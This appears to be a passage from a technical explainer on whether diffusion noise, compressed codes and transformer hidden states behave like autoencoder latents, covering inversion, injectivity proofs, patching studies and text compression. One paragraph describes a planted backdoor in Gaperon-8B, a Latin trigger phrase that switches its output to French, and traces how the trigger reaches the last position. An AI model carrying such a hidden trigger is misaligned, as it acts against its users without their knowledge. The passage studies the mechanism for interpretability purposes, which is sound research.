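A usable point must have the right length and also resemble a random sample in many other respects. Bodin and colleagues gave the model a vector of the most likely length whose entries were all equal, and generation failed. Generation also fails at the origin, where the prior is densest. In 16,384 dimensions, the density there is about e^8192 times the density at a typical draw, but the region around the origin has so little volume that draws practically never land in it.

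Inverting a photograph often produces noise that isn't Gaussian. Bodin and colleagues found that many inversions regenerated the original image accurately but failed a statistical test for Gaussian noise, and that interpolating between these often gave poor images. *There and Back Again* reports that the recovered noise visibly varies less in smooth areas of the picture, such as a plain background. Such departures from Gaussian noise probably explain why *NoiseDiffusion* (2024) found noticeable artifacts when interpolating between natural photographs but none between images the model had generated.

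Averaging more images makes the problem worse. In Landolsi and Kahl's analysis, the random parts of N noise vectors partly cancel, so their average must be scaled up by about √N to reach the right length. Any small bias the vectors share grows by the same factor. With 96 photographs of tree frogs, that factor is nearly ten, and the rescaled average produced a degenerate image despite its correct length.

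### How smooth is the map from noise to image?

The two-point dataset from the VAE example, +1 and −1, shows that deterministic sampling can be perfect and still jump. At noise level t, the best guess at the original number is

x̂₀ = tanh( √α_t · x_t / (1 − α_t) )

This curve has the same S-shape as the VAE's decoder. Early in sampling, α_t is near zero and the curve is almost flat, so the guess is close to 0 everywhere. As the noise falls, the curve steepens into a step. A path that starts at 0 stays there by symmetry, and paths of the differential equation cannot cross, so every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, as in Rezende and Viola's cell-shaped solution for the VAE.

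The same argument applies to any finite training set. A perfect denoiser would send almost every starting vector to one of the training images, with nothing in between. The training loss therefore does not require the gradual changes that people see in real models. These changes must come from the network's imperfect fit, which lets it generate images that were not in the training data.

Researchers have reported different results on how gradually images change as the starting noise is interpolated. Song and colleagues interpolated between random starting vectors and described the results as semantically meaningful. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) found that interpolating the noise did not change the image's content smoothly, and added a separate learned code to make the changes smooth. Guo and colleagues found sudden changes along slerp paths in Stable Diffusion, including photographs of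 dogs that turned into cartoons partway and grassland that was in neither original image.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on 500 prompts. For each prompt, they generated 11 images along a path between two noise vectors and computed the pixel distance between consecutive images. Their score is the standard deviation of these distances, so a path of equal steps scores zero. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a penalty that pushes the denoiser's output to change in constant proportion to small changes in the noise.

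| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Unevenness of steps | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion) | 38.63 | 12.70 |
| 0.1 | 24.23 | 12.15 |
| 1 | 16.54 | 12.10 |
| 10 | 11.51 | 17.44 |

A moderate penalty more than halved the unevenness without reducing image quality, but a stronger one made the images worse. Inversion also became more accurate, and the error of the simple DDIM method fell from 0.1756 to 0.1086. However, a low unevenness score doesn't show that the content changes sensibly, because a plain cross-fade between two photographs has perfectly equal steps and would score zero.

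The Lipschitz constant of the velocity along the sampling path limits how sensitive the map can be. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant L and sampling takes one unit of time, a small change in the starting noise can grow by a factor of at most e^L. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) measured this growth on a dataset with outliers and found factors above 4 in some places. Restricting the network's weights by spectral normalisation kept the growth low throughout. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, limits on how fast neighbouring paths can separate, and these limits do not worsen as the number of dimensions grows. No useful limit can hold for data like the two isolated points, where the exact map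 has a jump.

### The denoiser's activations

In many diffusion models, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that reduces its input to a coarse grid with many channels and then expands it again. Skip connections carry finer detail directly from the first half to the second. Kwon and colleagues proposed treating the activations at the coarsest grid, collected over all denoising steps, as a latent space, which they called h-space.

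*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) summarises Kwon and colleagues' findings that adding the same vector has the same effect on different images, that a longer vector has a stronger effect, and that the effects of several vectors combine. To find such vectors without labels, Haas and colleagues generated many faces, recorded the activations, and computed the directions along which the activations varied most. Several of these directions corresponded to pose, age, gender or smiling. Random directions of the same length hardly changed the image, and longer random steps quickly degraded it.

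These activations carry only some of the information that determines the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped them between two samples and kept the noise fixed, features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed the same. The rest of the information reaches the output through the noisy image and the skip connections.

Nobody trained the U-Net to have such directions. In this respect, its activations are more like a language model's hidden states than a VAE's codes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, so its denoiser has no coarse middle layer of this kind.

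### The four properties

For the starting noise, the "decoder" in the table is the whole chain of denoising steps. Training covers the region where starting vectors fall, but it does not require neighbouring vectors to give similar images. The compressed code's decoder tolerates small changes. When Landolsi and Kahl shifted some of the numbers in the top quarter of a finished code, only that part of the image changed, and the change was hardly noticeable until the shift was large. The same shift in the starting noise disturbed generation much more.

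| Property | Starting noise | Compressed code | Denoiser activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Yes, N(0, I) | Yes, learned by the diffusion model | No |
| Bottleneck | No | Yes, mainly through its size | Only in part, because skip connections bypass it |
| One code per input | Yes, with deterministic sampling and a fixed prompt | Yes, as a grid of local vectors | No, a set for every denoising step, and incomplete |
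| Decoder trained on the neighbourhood of each code | In part | In part, with very little noise | No |

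## Does next-token training give hidden states a prior or a bottleneck?

Next-token training imposes no prior on hidden states and does not penalise them for carrying information. A hidden state is also large enough to identify any short prompt exactly, and a 2025 theorem shows that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. But identifying a prompt is a much weaker property than having a decoder that turns neighbouring states into similar text.

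### What the loss constrains

For a training text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ ln p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t)

with one term for each position t. The model computes each probability from the final hidden state at that position, by the softmax formula given earlier. If it gives "fish" a probability of 0.25 after "Thanks for all the", that position adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the loss. Unlike a VAE's loss, this one has no reconstruction term, and no term compares the distribution of hidden states with N(0, I) or with any other distribution.

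Hidden states affect the loss only through the predictions they lead to. Let h be the normalised final state, p(v) the model's probability for token v, and w_v the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to v. The derivative of the loss at one position with respect to h is

Σ p(v) w_v − w_next

The gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state h is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the vector of the token that came next. Training moves h the opposite way, towards that token's vector and away from the average. Backpropagation then passes the correction down to earlier layers and, through attention, to earlier positions. The states there change in whatever way improves the predictions at their own position and later ones, and their distribution is a by-product. Developers usually also penalize large weights, but this restrains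 the parameters and doesn't specify where the states should lie.

Next-token training favours one kind of compression: merging the final states of prompts that have the same true next-token probabilities. A perfect model would make the same predictions for two such prompts, so their normalised final states would have to be equal unless some direction in the state had no effect on the predictions. Trained models, however, are far from merging these states.

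### How much a hidden state could hold

The loss contains no penalty on information, and most current models add no noise to their hidden states, so only the size of a state could make it a bottleneck. One token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,256), so the four-token prompt "Thanks for all the" carries at most 68. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly a thousand times as many.

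Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general bound. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of tokens N that the vector can specify satisfies

N ≤ d · b / log₂ V

For the state above, the bound is 3,862 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of English.

To find out how much of this capacity a model can use, Kuratov and colleagues froze Llama-3.1-8B and placed one extra vector in front of a text. They optimized a separate vector for each text by gradient descent until the model could reproduce the text from it. One vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books, with at least 99% of the tokens correct, and for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. By their measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits about a book passage, or about 7% of the vector's nominal capacity,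 and the model could predict the rest of the text by itself.

That experiment used vectors found by search, so it measures what a model can recover from an input vector, not what the model puts into its own hidden states. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) re-examines the method and finds that the frozen model doing the reconstruction sets the limit on how much can be recovered. It also reports that models lose capabilities when they work from such a vector, which would not happen if the vector encoded the meaning of the text.

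### Why different prompts almost never share a state

A hidden state with room for the prompt could still lose some of it, because several parts of a transformer discard information when considered alone. Layer normalisation, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. But in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the whole network's map from a prompt to the last hidden state at its last position is injective with probability one. This means that no two different prompts within the context window give the same state.

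The proof treats the hidden state as a function of the model's weights. Take two different prompts s and s′ and define

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and r for the last state. The prompts collide when g(θ) = 0. Attention, normalisation and the usual modern activation functions are all real-analytic, which means that each equals its own power series near every point. Combining such functions gives another real-analytic function, so g is one as well.

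A real-analytic function cannot be zero throughout a small region unless it is zero everywhere, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. (The older activation function ReLU is zero for all negative inputs but rises for positive ones, so the proof does not cover it directly.) If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off the layers leaves a state that is just that token's embedding plus its position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first difference. The weights that cause a collision must then form a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, and random initialisation has zero probability of landing in that set. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all of them at once.

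To show that training does not steer the weights onto the curve, Nikolaou and colleagues look at what one step of gradient descent does to a small volume of possible weights. The step is itself a real-analytic map. It can stretch or bend the volume, but it cannot flatten it into a set of measure zero, except at starting weights that themselves form such a set. The same holds after any finite number of steps. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

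A network with random weights already has the property before it has seen any text, and training preserves it. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether training has arranged the states in a useful way.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models, counting any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed corpus, compared the last states of all pairs, about five billion, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance found in four of the models.

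| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of code, differing only in trailing blank lines. In another test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. For Gemma 3 1B this meant more than 343 billion comparisons, again without a collision. Von Strauss found that the distances grow with depth mostly because the states get longer. Once he divided by the average length at each layer, the distances stayed roughly constant.

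Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether models merge the hidden states of prompts that call for the same continuation. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next token was always "dog", yet the distance between any two last-layer states was at least 3.5 in Mistral-7B and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The states still clearly depended on the passages, even though the passages were irrelevant to the answer. Training with an information penalty like the KL term would have favored removing this dependence.

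### Reading prompts back from hidden states

If every prompt has its own state, it should be possible to recover the prompt from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden state at every position in a single layer. For "Thanks for all the", it begins with the first state, which depends only on the first token. It runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state, and records "Thanks". It then keeps "Thanks" fixed and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it needs at most T · V trials.

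The algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, it tested about 270 candidates per token, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and took about nine minutes for ten tokens. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

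SIPIT works without a decoder. It runs the language model on guesses and compares the results with the given states, so it can only return a prompt that produces those states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that states altered by activation steering almost surely match no prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone. With only that state, SIPIT can't search position by position, and even four-token prompts number about 3 × 10²⁰.

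Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used GPT-2 and the states at every position, but replaced the repeated guessing with a continuous search. For each position, they adjusted an input vector until the model produced a state close to the target, then looked for a matching token among those nearest to the vector. With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 raised it to 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. Sometimes the search reproduced the state almost perfectly with a vector that lay nearer to the wrong tokens than to the correct one. So although different prompts have different states, a continuous input can evidently change a lot while the state barely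 changes.

SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts that both methods attempted and was at least 27 times faster. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tests other inversion methods on six language models, and they succeed with deep layers as well as shallow ones. One of these methods trains a separate network to translate hidden states into text, which is closer to what an autoencoder's decoder does.

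Several groups have trained networks like this to decode a single state. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used a model's output probabilities to calculate its final hidden state, up to an unknown linear transformation. They then trained a text-generating network on two million prompts to reconstruct the prompt from this transformed state. The table compares the network's success rate on one state of Llama 2 Chat with those of the two searches on GPT-2. Because the models and prompts differ, only the large gap between the rows is meaningful.

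| Method | States used | Test prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | Every position | 20 tokens, mostly sentences | 100% |
| Continuous search, widest setting | Every position | 10 tokens of web text | 97.5% |
| Trained network | One final state | Same kind as in its training | 24.3% |
| Trained network | One final state | Programming tasks | 3.2% |
| Trained network | One final state | Requests to an assistant | 1.5% |

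The network did better by looser standards than exact recovery. On the programming tasks, it got most of the individual tokens right. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) tries to recover only a prompt's meaning. Its attack estimates one hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B from a device's physical emissions, and a network trained on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and states then generates a prompt from that estimate. So people can build approximate decoders for single hidden states after the language model has been trained, much as they could for any informative measurement. The language model's own training didn't include a decoder of this kind, and these networks learned from states that real prompts had produced.

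### What injectivity leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the distance between two states is greater than zero but gives no minimum. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that the distance can become arbitrarily small. The proof compares a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. As the sequence grows, the two final states converge, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. Roughly, attention forms averages, and adding one more "1" to hundreds of them hardly changes the average. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varied digits delayed the convergence, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

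The two theorems are compatible, because a distance can shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. But computers round numbers, and the common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. With rounding, exact injectivity must fail for long prompts. A state of 65,536 bits has 2^65,536 possible values. There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last state whatever the weights are, and Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text is much more predictable, so the argument doesn't imply that anyone will meet two sensible documents with the same state.

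Von Strauss tested coarser rounding on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. When he rounded the stored states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to eight bits per number, they all stayed distinct. At four bits, 1,713 pairs became identical, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no identical states in four-bit models, but they rounded the weights and kept the states in finer precision. Von Strauss also shows that states stay distinct if the error in each is less than half the smallest distance between any two of them, and that a larger error can make two of them identical.

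He also reports that the states move less per changed token as prompts get longer. Part of this decrease comes from dividing by the number of changed tokens. His random pairs are mostly unrelated texts that differ at nearly every position, so longer prompts give a smaller result even if the distance between the states stays the same.

Even a guaranteed minimum distance between hidden states wouldn't provide a smooth decoder. A cryptographic hash function turns each file into a short string of digits, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Yet nearby hashes don't imply similar files, and the average of two hashes means nothing. Injectivity alone doesn't distinguish hidden states from hashes. A decoder that returns different texts for two states a distance m apart must change its output completely over that distance, so its slope must be at least proportional to 1/m. The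 theorem gives no lower limit for m and therefore no upper limit for the slope.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a similar gap between identifying a prompt and recovering it. They proved that enough responses from a model would uniquely identify the hidden instruction that shaped them. In practice, their search recovered instructions with a similar meaning, and most standard methods recovered nothing recognisable.

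### Limits that transformers do have

Layer normalisation limits scale by giving every vector of 4,096 numbers a length of √4,096, or 64, before applying the learned gain and offset. The normalised states therefore lie on a sphere, which slightly resembles a prior, but nothing specifies their distribution over it. Normalisation also removes only two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation. Each layer normalises only the copy it reads, so the stream itself is not confined to the sphere.

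Some older models, including GPT-2, used dropout during training, which sets randomly chosen numbers in each layer's output to zero before adding the output to the stream. This added noise to the hidden states, and later layers had to work despite it. But no KL term kept the noise large relative to the distances between states, so training could make the states robust by spreading them out or storing information redundantly. In the experiment with images of lines, randomly deleting parts of an autoencoder's code gave abrupt jumps between images. Most recent large models do not use dropout.

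Each attention head reads only a small subspace of the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head projects a state of 4,096 numbers down to 128 before comparing it with other states or copying anything from it. This limits what one head can move between positions, but other heads read other subspaces, and the full state stays in the residual stream.

The output layer has the tightest limit. It computes 128,256 logits from 4,096 numbers by a linear map, so the possible logit vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. In a toy model whose state is a single number h and whose three tokens have output vectors −1, 0 and 1, the logits are −h, 0 and h, so the middle token can never be the most probable. If the state has two numbers, the output vectors can be placed around a circle, and any token becomes the most probable when the state points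 toward its vector. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired accuracy, however large the vocabulary. The rank limit is therefore less restrictive than it looks, although it still rules out some complete distributions.

Unlike an autoencoder's narrow code, which restricts what the decoder can learn about the input, the output layer restricts which predictions the model can express from a state it has already computed. Its low rank even helps an attacker recover that state. Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 of the 100,277 token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would be enough to determine its final state up to a linear transformation.

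Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training. The error signal has one number per vocabulary token and must pass back through the same narrow layer before it reaches any hidden state. In five model families, the component that the layer discards was 95–99% as long as the full signal. More of the signal survives than these percentages suggest, because the lengths of perpendicular components add by Pythagoras's theorem. A random subspace of 4,096 dimensions out of 128,256 would discard a component 98.4% as long as the original and still keep one 18% as long. The comparison does suggest that the layer is no better than a random subspace at keeping the useful part of the signal.

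Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same transformer, with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, and varied only the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model matched the rank-32 model's final loss with about one sixteenth of the training text. Limiting the output layer's rank thus slowed learning even though the hidden states stayed the same size. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a second route from the hidden states to the prediction, which eases both the limit on the logits and the loss of training signal.

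## Is an input stored as one vector or as many?

A transformer stores an input as many vectors, one for each token after each layer. A prompt of T tokens in a model of L layers therefore produces T × L hidden states, and the model can use those at every position when it predicts the next token. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, but its vector mostly holds the information needed to predict the next token. Researchers have encoded long texts in one or a few vectors, but nearly always with extra training or a separate search for each text.

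### The grid and the cache

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 hidden states, or about 131 million numbers. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up 262 megabytes. The prompt itself contains at most about 17,000 bits of information, or two kilobytes. The hidden states cannot contain more information about the prompt than that, because the model computes them from the prompt. They do store the results of that computation, which the model can use when processing later tokens without repeating the work.

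Later positions read this grid through attention. From the state at each position, every attention head computes three shorter vectors, called a query q, a key k and a value v. Queries and keys set the attention weights, and the values are what the head mixes:

output at t = Σ a_ts v_s, with a_ts proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √128)

Here s runs over all positions up to and including t, the weights a_ts sum to one, and 128 is the length of a key.

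No position attends to later ones, so adding a token leaves all earlier hidden states unchanged. Software therefore computes each position's keys and values once, stores them in a key-value cache, and can then discard the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, several query heads share each key and value, so every position has eight keys and eight values per layer. For 1,000 tokens, the cache holds about 66 million numbers, half as many as the grid.

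Each layer computes its keys and values from the state it receives, so no layer computes any from the final state. The final state therefore affects later positions only through the token the model chooses. All other information about the text reaches the next position through the cache. An autoencoder's decoder needs only the code, whereas the usual procedure for generating text could not continue from the last hidden state without the cache.

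### What the last position holds

As Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, only the last position can attend to the entire prompt. By the injectivity theorem, its state almost surely identifies the prompt. But this doesn't show that the model uses that state as a record of the prompt. Researchers test this with patching. They run the model on one prompt, the donor, and record a hidden state. Then they run it on a second prompt, replace the state at the same layer with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers run. *Look Before You Leap* (2023), a study of retrieval tasks, explains that the later layers then work on a mixture of the two prompts.

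In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched four open models with three to eight billion parameters. One test took the state at the last position of a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. When patched at its most effective middle layer, each model answered "French" in 79–86% of cases, applying the donor prompt's question to the original country. In at most 11% of cases it answered "Japanese", which would be the expected answer if the state stood for the whole donor prompt. The patch changed the question from capital to language but left the country as France, because later layers still fetched the country from its own position.

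Agarwal then compared prompts that asked the same question about different countries. In early and middle layers, patching the state at the country's position gave the donor's answer in 90–100% of cases, while patching the last position did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, patching the country's position gave the donor's answer in 2–4% of cases, and patching the last position did so in 88–97%. In Llama-3-8B, the change came at around layer 20 of 32. The prompts were short phrases with one blank to fill, and this comparison used only 83 pairs, but all four models showed the same shift from the country's position to the last. A late patch at the last position cannot alter the states at "France", so later tokens can still use that information.

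In some tasks, the last state holds a reference to the answer before it holds the answer itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believed a container held. In one story, the first drink was beer and the second, the correct answer, was coffee. The researchers replaced the state at the prompt's final colon with the state from another story, which had different drinks and whose correct answer was the first one, tea. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. When they did it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". So in the middle layers, the last state carried something like "the first drink", and only later layers copied the word itself from its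 own position.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would lead to this arrangement because a model processing a story cannot predict which question will follow. It can store useful information at the positions where it arises, with something like an address attached, and retrieve it when the question arrives.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found a similar sequence in a model that processes both images and text. A reference to the answer appeared at the final colon in layers 23–29, and the answer itself from layer 30. A word naming a shape earlier in the prompt also affected the answer. Replacing the state at any one position between that word and the colon never changed the answer, so the information there must have been spread over several positions.

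*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that references of this kind can take three forms. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by "Who loves pie?" The last state can refer to an entry by its place in the list, by the word it was paired with, or by a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 entries, Gemma 2 2B relied on place for entries near the start and the end, but place explained only about 20% of its answers in the middle. The direct pointer helps because, under causal attention, a state cannot draw on later text. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the states at "Ann" cannot contain anything about pie, and searching them for "pie" would fail.

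Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether the last position holds a summary of everything described so far. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, then added, removed or moved some objects, and finally asked about one box. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the last position. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes that predicted which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The last state apparently contained the contents of only the box in question, not all seven.

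This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of the state's numbers can reveal. The state could encode the other objects' locations nonlinearly. Still, Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model updates a record of the objects' locations as they move. When the prompt removes an object from a box, the model tags the object, and the tag suppresses it as an answer everywhere. The researchers used this finding to correctly predict new kinds of errors.

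Kulumba and colleagues describe a case in which all the information that triggers a behavior does pass through one position. Gaperon-8B has a planted backdoor, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the phrase into the last position, and corrupting the state there, at any layer, stopped the switch completely. But that state needs to carry only an instruction about the output language, which is far less information than the text of the prompt.

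### Where names and their attributes sit

Researchers who need one vector for a name often take the hidden state at its last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) supports this choice by suggesting that factual knowledge about a name of several tokens may build up from token to token and come together at the last. That hidden state would then slightly resemble an autoencoder's code.

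Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured how much of a name this state retains. They took the state at the last token of a name in a news text, fed it back into the same model, and added a trained vector that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced about 65% of the names exactly. When Phi-2, one of these models, also had the original text as input, it reproduced 93%. Without the original text, the rate for arbitrary three-token stretches was only 9%.

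Models therefore gather the parts of a name into one state, but they don't do this for every phrase. Common names were easier to recover than rare ones, and the number of tokens mattered less. The model presumably filled in much of each name from what it had learned, as a person can complete "Mandelb…" without seeing the rest. The wrong answers also tended to be close in meaning to the right ones.

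A single position can hold information about two characters at once. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the states at the end of each sentence. The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's as well. The two traits lay along largely unrelated directions, so they hardly interfered with each other.

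A model does not always use the information that a probe can find in its states. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the states at Bob's tokens also contain Alice's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model for the name of the tall character and patched in states from a list with the traits rearranged. Patching Alice's tokens changed the answer, but patching Bob's had no effect. The states at Bob's tokens did matter when the question was who came after Alice.

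Models have particular difficulty with sentences that require one token to hold two separate facts. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" and a second sentence with drinks and the roles reversed, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at recalling who prepared what. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually handled the combined form, so newer models may have found ways around the problem.

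A model that has to repeat a name copies it mainly from the name's own position. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 100 names and found that two groups of layers in the second half of the model do nearly all the copying. They then stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, while the last position still could. Almost half the time, the model referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". Letting the other words attend to the name in just two early layers restored much of the exact copying.

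He and colleagues found that these other words mostly help the last position attend to the name rather than storing it themselves. The exceptions were closely associated descriptions, such as "a physicist" for Einstein. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) likewise reports that, in the later layers of a Gemma model, the position of an object's name contributes to the final prediction without going through the label of the box that holds the object.

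### One vector for a long text

However, Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a single input vector. This shows that one vector can be enough for a long text, but they found the vector through a search; the model did not produce it by processing the text. Each search ran for up to 5,000 optimisation steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts. The vector also took up slightly more bits than the plain text.

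The vectors also don't behave like the codes of an autoencoder. Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points, using a smaller model and 64-token passages. The vectors they found for one passage were often no closer to each other than to vectors for other passages. In every case they examined, reconstruction errors appeared along the straight line between two vectors for the same passage.

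*Progressive Cramming* found another problem with how the original experiment measured success. At each step, the test gave the model the correct preceding tokens, even if the model would have got them wrong. In one set of trials, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1% by this measure but only 0.4% when it had to write the text unaided. The errors were mostly in the first two tokens, and a wrong start made the model get the rest wrong. *Progressive Cramming* then lengthened the text one token at a time, requiring perfect reconstruction at each stage. This produced vectors that worked unaided for 1,438 tokens on average, which shows that the large capacity is real.

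They also looked for a coding scheme that many texts could share. For 50 book passages, they trained a common 256-dimensional subspace and one vector within it for each passage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters could then reproduce an average of 742 tokens per passage. When they froze the subspace and searched within it for vectors for 50 new passages, the average fell to about nine tokens. Adding such a vector also greatly harmed a model's other capabilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation where guessing would score 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% normally and 40.8% with such a vector in front of the text, although the text was still there.

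### Summary tokens

Other researchers train a model to compress text in a single pass, without a new search for each text. The table gives the compression that Kuratov and colleagues report for these methods in their review, next to their own result.

| Method | What produces the compressed vectors | Tokens per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Single input vector | A separate search for each text, with the model frozen | Up to 1,568 |
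| Gist tokens | The language model, fine-tuned with a special attention mask | Up to 26, with minor loss |
| In-Context Autoencoder | A fine-tuned copy of the model, with the original as decoder | 4 |
| 500xCompressor | An extension of the autoencoder approach, with further training tasks | Up to 480, with substantial loss |

Gist tokens are the clearest example of a bottleneck that ordinary training lacks. They are extra tokens placed after a prompt. During fine-tuning, the mask stops later tokens from attending to the prompt, so any information they use from it has to pass through the gist tokens. In ordinary training, every earlier position stays readable, so the model has no reason to pack the whole prompt into the last one. Even a gist token leaves keys and values at every layer, so later tokens read a whole column of the grid and not a single vector.

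The In-Context Autoencoder is closer to an autoencoder in the strict sense, because it is trained partly to reconstruct the text from the compressed vectors. However, it still uses several vectors per text and has no prior. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses compression for a different purpose. A trained network turns each short piece of written reasoning into a fixed-size block of vectors, which the model adds to the tokens that follow. The earlier text stays in the key-value cache, so the block does not have to represent it.

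### Sentence embeddings

A search engine may represent each document by one vector, called a sentence or text embedding, and return the documents whose vectors lie closest to that of the query. Many embedding models start out as language models. Their developers take the final hidden state at the last position, or an average over all positions, and usually fine-tune the model with a contrastive loss. For a text x with a matching text x⁺, such as a question and its answer, a common form is

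loss = −ln [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, x_j)/τ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the matching text and a set of unrelated ones. The loss falls when the embedding of x moves towards that of its match and away from the others. Since the comparison uses nothing but the embeddings, each of them has to represent its text alone.

Morand and colleagues cite evidence that sentence-embedding models encode almost all the tokens of a sentence, and note that language models have no training objective that requires this. The contrastive loss used to train embedding models doesn't train a decoder, so turning an embedding back into text requires training one separately.

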